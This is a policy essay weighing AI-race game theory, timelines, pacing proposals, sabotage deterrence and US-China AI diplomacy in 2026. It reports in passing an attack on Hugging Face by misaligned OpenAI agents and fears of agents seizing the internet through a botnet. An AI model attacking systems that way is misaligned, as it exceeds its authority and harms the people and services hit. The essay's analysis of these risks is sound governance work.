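These models treat the two countries as equals, but one of them is usually ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a front-runner and a follower, each of which can race or pause. Four variables determine what they do:

- The capability gap is how far the front-runner is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
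- The cost of losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely. A C of 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unclear it is what building superintelligence would take. When it is high, racing does less to improve a country's odds.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses and wins has none. They base the 15% on surveys that asked AI researchers about bad outcomes from AI in general, not specifically from a race. Racing also makes a country faster. With low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), racing against an equally capable rival that has paused raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

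The appendix to the paper has formulas for how high C must be before a country pauses. Let L be the country's chance of losing if both make the same choice, s the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and B = (1 − s)/σ the speed advantage from racing. A country pauses alongside a rival that has paused if

C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)L / (1 − s) − 1

It pauses even if the rival races when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)L / (1 − s) − 1

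For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, L is 0.5 and B is 1.5, which puts the first threshold at about 1.6 and the second at about 8.9. When one country is ahead, the two countries have different thresholds, because the follower has more to gain by cutting corners. The table compares an even race with one in which the front-runner has a 90% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

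| Outcome | What the countries do | C in an even race | C with a 90% favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

Less extreme assumptions make a pause easier. In an even race, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

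Someone who wants the United States to use part of its lead for safety should worry most about subversion. The front-runner has enough of a lead to pause, but pausing gives the follower a chance to overtake it. A large lead therefore makes a pause safe only if the follower also fears losing control of AI enough not to take that chance.

The result also depends on the 15% risk. At a 5% risk, the thresholds for an even race with low uncertainty are about 2.9 and 5.2. At a 90% risk, each country would pause alongside the other however it valued a catastrophe, but would pause alone only if C were above 400. That threshold is so high partly because the formulas make a riskier race a faster one, so a country that paused alone would almost certainly lose and its pause would prevent hardly any danger. This supports MIRI's view that a worldwide halt is worth far more than an American one.

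### What the model leaves out

In this model, after both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of losing control, and each has the same odds of winning as before. The front-runner therefore gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a pause. MIRI, by contrast, expects its halt to last for decades, during which the front-runner would lose its lead and nobody would have superintelligence. The model is good evidence that two self-interested countries could agree to take enough time for safety if they knew that safety was achievable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would give up superintelligence indefinitely.

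Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. In their model, the countries choose once, cannot react to each other, know exactly who is ahead, and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Each country acts as a single decision-maker, although a president facing reelection might care more about the next four years. The race ends with the first superintelligence, so a loser never builds a second one that might escape control. Roussel and colleagues expect adding more countries would make a pause less stable, while uncertainty about who is ahead would make it more stable.

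They also argue that leaders increasingly fear losing control, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI. Public concern has clearly grown, but this evidence is fairly weak because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and none of it shows how a leader would weigh a catastrophe against winning. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence and so has a stake in showing that a prohibition is realistic.

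### What a nearer date changes

A person can also change sides just by changing when they expect superintelligence. The date has at least three effects, and they don't all favor the same policy. Suppose the official from the earlier example initially estimates a 25% risk of catastrophe and a 40% chance of getting a treaty. Racing is slightly better, because the chance of getting a treaty would have to be 48% for pursuing one to be as good. Now suppose the official comes to expect superintelligence much sooner.

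| Effect of the nearer date | Chance of a treaty | Chance needed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 48% | Race |
| Risk of catastrophe rises to 50% | 40% | 22% | Treaty |
| Chance of a treaty falls to 10% | 10% | 48% | Race |
| Chance of winning the race rises to 95% | 40% | 74% | Race |
| All three | 10% | 33% | Race |

Treaty advocates such as Bensinger stress the first effect, while skeptics of diplomacy stress the second because negotiators and inspectors need time. Aschenbrenner also stresses the value of a lead. A nearer date gives China less time to overtake the United States, so the current US lead is more likely to last until the end of the race, and a failed negotiation would waste more of that lead.

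With these numbers, the three effects together favor racing, but the result depends on the official's starting beliefs. If the official already put the risk at 90% and kept it there, a treaty would need only about an 8% chance of success after the other two changes, so a 10% chance would be enough. News that superintelligence may arrive in 2028 can therefore make each camp more certain that it was right.

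The conflict would ease if AGI arrived later. A Lawfare article disputing Aschenbrenner's timeline argues that another decade would allow progress on both alignment and trust between governments, and that nobody would need to take desperate steps to win by 2027. Someone who favors a national project because they expect AGI soon might therefore favor patient diplomacy if they expected it later.

Abraham and colleagues also study the timing directly, in a version of their model with many rounds. In each round both countries choose a pace, and there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. While they wait, each earns something from ordinary AI. Let C now stand for what a country earns in a round when both keep the normal pace, and F for what it would earn by accelerating alone. Both keep the normal pace if

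((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

They conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is further away, but this follows from their formula only when the gain from accelerating is larger than the added risk. Suppose the gain is 0.21, as before, the added risk lowers the payoff by 0.1, and each round lasts a year. If AGI is ten years away on average (p = 0.9), countries keep cooperating as long as doing so gives each of them at least 0.012 a year more than accelerating would. If AGI is two years away on average (p = 0.5), cooperating has to give them at least 0.11 a year more, about nine times as much.

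When the loss from the added risk is 0.3, more than the gain, the effect reverses. With AGI ten years away, cooperation would break down if accelerating earned a country more than 0.01 extra a year. With AGI two years away, it would survive until the extra earnings reached 0.09, because the danger is close enough to outweigh quick profits. A nearer date therefore makes governments that mainly want to win race harder and gives governments that mainly fear a catastrophe more reason to stop.

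A short timeline weakens one reason to cooperate in either case. In another version of the model, each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This threat strongly deters cheating when the countries expect to deal with each other for decades. But if AGI might arrive next year, a cheater could win before the punishment hurt it.

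## Proposals that join a national lead to an agreement

Governments have options besides racing for superintelligence or halting its development. A country can try to stay ahead while it negotiates, and rivals can agree to slow down without stopping. Several people who expect AGI soon want pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI progress. Others would use sabotage or trade to make racing less attractive.

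### Amodei's position before September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began close to those who favor a national project. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries might decide they were better off accepting the same terms. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China after an American victory follows similar reasoning, but Amodei wanted companies to build the technology and never called for a single government project.

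In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei still thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. But he thought that if export controls held autocracies back for a few years, democracies could slow down slightly and spend some of that time building AI more carefully.

By June, Amodei wanted binding regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, outside testers would check each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He allowed that the most powerful systems might soon look more like weaponizable nuclear material and need stricter rules, but he didn't want to write those rules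 yet.

His views on foreign policy had changed less. The Decoder said the June essay followed Cold War logic, with democracies using supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic likewise argued that democracies must lead, and that their main task was not to waste the advantage they already had.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

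In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society might need the option to buy time, but that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to control the speed of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request and stressed that it was a request to prepare. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

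Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that week he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. It also described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no laboratory could risk starting one alone.

The US government could already delay some models. Fortune reports that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. But a company that can't sell a model can still use it to build the next one. The letter called for tools that would apply to this internal use.

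The letter adopts the treaty camp's main practical demand, to build verification methods before anyone agrees to use them. It is easy to support because it leaves open when to slow down, by how much and who decides. Its weakest point is that these methods may not be ready in time. If secure monitoring chips take two to five years to develop, as MIRI's drafters assumed, an effort that began in July 2026 might produce them only after superintelligence arrives.

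### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimated that this might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought every frontier company should act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

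He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its competitors.
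2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Antitrust law is an obvious obstacle, since it generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

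Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying those models to prevent such dangers, he argues, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do show these problems, so researchers can learn from them. He believes one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

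Aschenbrenner also wants to use part of a lead to work on safety, but he would merge the American laboratories so that they stop racing one another. Amodei would keep them separate and have them slow down together. Amodei's plan is easier to start because one company can take the first step this year without an act of Congress.

Embedded evaluators could also see what a permitted model is working on, which chip inspectors can't. However, the company can limit what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment. China would have even less reason to rely on an American evaluator inside an American company, unless Chinese experts could do the same work.

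### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also pace frontier development as a whole and set a speed limit on using AI to build better AI.

Under the speed limit, a company that develops a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that draws partly on Reuters. The company is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new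 essay* (Lotz, 2026) treated this delay as the main news in the essay.

A fixed wait has little effect on slow progress but would greatly slow an intelligence explosion. The table shows the factor by which the wait would lengthen the time between generations of models if a company did no work on the next one while waiting.

| Time per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
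|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 60 days | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 14 days | 2.0 | 5.3 | 7.4 |

A company could complete at most about four generations of models a year under a 90-day wait, however good the models became. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26, which would barely limit the company. The real effect would be smaller than the table shows, because researchers and older models could keep working during the wait. Companies might also release many small improvements and argue that none of them was a much stronger model.

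Two 90-day waits would use up the six-month lead over China that MIRI estimated. Amodei therefore wants to seek coordination with China and also "hold the line" on export controls. He says pacing need not mean giving up the American lead. Much of the evidence suggests that Chinese companies depend heavily on American chips and models. If so, an American slowdown would slow them somewhat too.

### Why Amodei still opposes a halt

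Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed people could build AI safely. He also argues that developers' choices can change the chance of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice.

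The invented example of the American official shows how someone with moderate fears could prefer pacing to both racing and a treaty. At a 25% risk of catastrophe, racing scored 0.645 and an attempt at a treaty with a 40% chance of success scores about 0.62. Suppose pacing lowers the risk to 15%, but also lowers the chance of beating China from 80% to 70%. It then scores

0.85 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.67

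This is slightly better than either alternative. If the official thinks the risk is 90% and expects pacing to lower it only to 88%, pacing scores 0.095, while a treaty attempt with a 10% chance of success scores 0.11. So the case for pacing depends mostly on how much a year or two can reduce the risk.

That is also where MIRI's argument conflicts most directly with Amodei's. If alignment could take generations of researchers, one extra year would barely help. If the first informative test of a superintelligence comes when it can already take over, a 90-day study of a weaker model might reassure people without making them safer. Amodei can reply that the halt MIRI wants may never happen, while a company can begin pacing now. That is a good reason to pace development while seeking a halt, but it doesn't show that pacing would be enough.

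People less worried about extinction object for other reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. A slowdown could help the leading company keep its place. Investors did not seem alarmed by this one, since Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

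Anthropic's interest in the policy is a good reason to give the evaluators legal independence and apply the same limits to everyone. But it is a weak reason to reject pacing, because a rule that benefits a company can also make the public safer. Amodei's third step is the weakest part of the plan because he wants China to accept limits on AI while the United States continues to deny it chips. Chinese leaders could see this as a request to stay permanently in second place.

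### Plan A

"Plan A" would slow AI down for much longer than Amodei proposes, but it would still move toward superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used the name in 2025 for the best of several scenarios, which he ordered by how much political will there was to deal with misalignment. In Plan A, governments make an international agreement strong enough to remove most of the pressure to race, so developers can slow down for about ten years and put enormous effort into safety and security. AI safety researchers have since discussed several versions, including the one Forethought criticized, in which chip building continues.

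Plan A takes international limits and inspection from the treaty camp. It also draws on the hope of Aschenbrenner, who favors a national project, that AI systems can help align their successors. Developers would advance a little, study the new systems, use the trustworthy ones for alignment research, and continue only when supervisors from several countries were satisfied.

MIRI's draft also ends with the world building superintelligence, so the two plans differ mainly in where they stop and what people do while they wait. MIRI would stop before AI can automate AI research, perhaps for decades, and leave alignment to people. Plan A lets AI become capable enough that it could be very useful for safety research, but AI that capable is also more dangerous if its supervisors are wrong.

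A shorter agreement has less time to fall apart. If each year carries an independent 2% chance of collapse, a ten-year slowdown has an 18% chance of failing before it ends, while a thirty-year halt has a 45% chance. But supervised progress adds a danger of its own. If the slowdown includes ten advances in capability and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is nearly 10%. Someone who trusts alignment research more than governments should prefer Plan A on these numbers, and someone with the opposite view should prefer a halt. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

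The hardest part of Plan A is stopping a cheater late in the process. Every permitted advance gives a potential cheater better automated researchers to start with, so breakout time shrinks as the plan succeeds. If countries have also kept building chips, a collapse of the agreement could lead to the very fast intelligence explosion that Forethought warns about. Inspectors would also have to tell approved AI research from forbidden AI research, which is far harder than checking that a data center has no power, as they would under a crude halt.

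### Deterrence by sabotage

Pacing and Plan A both need China's consent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a policy that relies on threats instead. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and the expectation of sabotage would deter each of them from trying.

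Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as having an insider damage a training run. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and as a last resort bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors argued that states already had the means to do much of this, so something close to this deterrence already existed. To make it more stable, they proposed that governments explain in advance how they would respond, build large data centers away from cities, and allow some inspection so that rivals don't attack an ordinary project by mistake. The United States would meanwhile keep AI away from terrorists and compete in making chips and using AI.

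"Superintelligence Strategy," by Dan Hendrycks and his coauthors, shares Aschenbrenner's belief that superintelligence could decide the balance of power, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a national project. It warns that a huge secret effort would invite the attack its builders feared. The paper shares the treaty camp's aim of preventing anyone from racing to superintelligence, but would rely on fear of sabotage to do so. MIRI would rely mainly on an agreement, although its draft also allows attacks on a violator as a last resort.

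The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear attacker risks losing its cities, but a state whose AI project suffers sabotage may lose only the project. Suppose a successful bid is worth W, a sabotaged one costs L, and sabotage works with probability s. The state is better off not trying if

s > W / (W + L)

A 10% chance of loss is enough to deter a state if the loss would be nine times the possible gain, as it might be in a nuclear war. But a state that expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world, and would lose only data centers, could plausibly see the gain as nine times the loss. Sabotage would then have to work more than 90% of the time to deter it.

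Reliable sabotage would be difficult. A state could protect its data centers, spread them out, or keep copies of its models elsewhere and resume work after an attack. An intelligence explosion might also finish before a rival realized what was happening. Physical attacks would probably work better than cyberattacks, but bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. MIRI's governance team rated the risk of war as high in its own version of this scenario.

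It's also unclear what counts as a bid for dominance. AI research speeds up gradually, inside private companies that sell useful products, and no single training run marks the point at which a rival should strike. Two weeks before Trump and Xi met in November 2026, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. News reports and official accounts of the meeting describe talks on trade, AI safety and export controls, and don't mention a threat of sabotage. The Chinese government may not have seen the acceleration as a bid for dominance, or may not have believed the estimate, and in either case deterrence can't slow research that rivals don't recognize as dangerous.

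The threat of sabotage may be more useful as support for an agreement than on its own. If governments have already agreed on a limit and a way to inspect for violations, everyone knows which actions would justify an attack, and false alarms are less likely.

### Salib's trade pressure

In October 2026, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed that the United States use trade pressure to bring China into a pacing deal. His proposal combines the treaty camp's aim of mutual restraint with the other camp's willingness to use American power. A trade penalty would be much less dangerous than an airstrike. Unlike sabotage, a tariff is public, and a government can raise it gradually and remove it when the other side complies.

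The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues gives an idea of how large the pressure would have to be. In that model, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating alone and loses c through added risk. If accelerating also brings a trade penalty t, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when

c + t > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With the earlier numbers, the gain was 0.21 and the added risk reduced it by 0.1, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.11, more than a tenth of the value of getting AGI first. A government that sees AI mainly as a way to improve its factories might give up that much to protect its exports, but one that expects superintelligence to decide who rules the world would not. Most evidence from 2025 suggests that China was closer to the factory view, which makes trade pressure more promising while Beijing remains unconvinced about superintelligence.

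An unconvinced Chinese government may also see pacing as a pretext for keeping China poor. It could retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. The two governments then settled for a truce. A penalty would also have to do its damage before the race was over, but losing export markets takes several years to do that, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence in 2028.

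So far, tariffs have been falling. In September 2026 the United States and China endorsed a reciprocal tariff reduction covering $30 billion. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the reduction and the AI talks as separate outcomes, with no condition connecting them. The United States has therefore been trading away some of its leverage without asking for restraint on AI in return. It could still make further reductions conditional on pacing, which China might accept more readily than new tariffs.

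### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Hopes for a larger deal rose before Xi's state visit to Washington on September 23 to 25. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put concern about catastrophic risks at the top of the agenda. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw a chance to cooperate on AI's worst dangers.

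The results were close to what Campbell expected. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", in place of "artificial intelligence". The name is therefore not evidence that the talks concern AI smarter than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts considered the working groups important.

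An incident channel is still worth having. It resembles the secure lines of communication that Scher and colleagues put in the second of their six stages, two stages before their agreement would take effect.

Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control. Earlier that month, Trump had said, "Whoever wins with AI wins", and played down the need to slow AI development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, the Cornell scholar who edited the volume on the AGI race, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which she thought made strong joint action very difficult.

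The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at an Asia-Pacific summit. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that AI had harmful elements that people must manage carefully. Xi asked for coordination between the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) both report these positions. The EconoTimes article adds that the Chinese ministry's account includes a call by Trump for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism.

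BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Without a text or a list of measures, that phrase could cover almost anything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

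Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi had not resolved their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day they met.

Xi's requests for coordination are some evidence that China would discuss pacing, but a country that is behind has a reason to want the leader to slow down. A treaty like MIRI's is very unlikely while Trump opposes global regulation. His opposition doesn't rule out a bilateral deal that he could present as protecting an American lead, which is roughly what Amodei is asking for.

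The United States would also need a way to hold its own companies to such a deal. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei welcomed it because it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms less favorably, saying the companies were to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. If Xi offered to slow down together, Trump could promise him little more than the companies' voluntary compliance. The law that Amodei outlined in November might give such a promise some force, but Congress would have to pass it.
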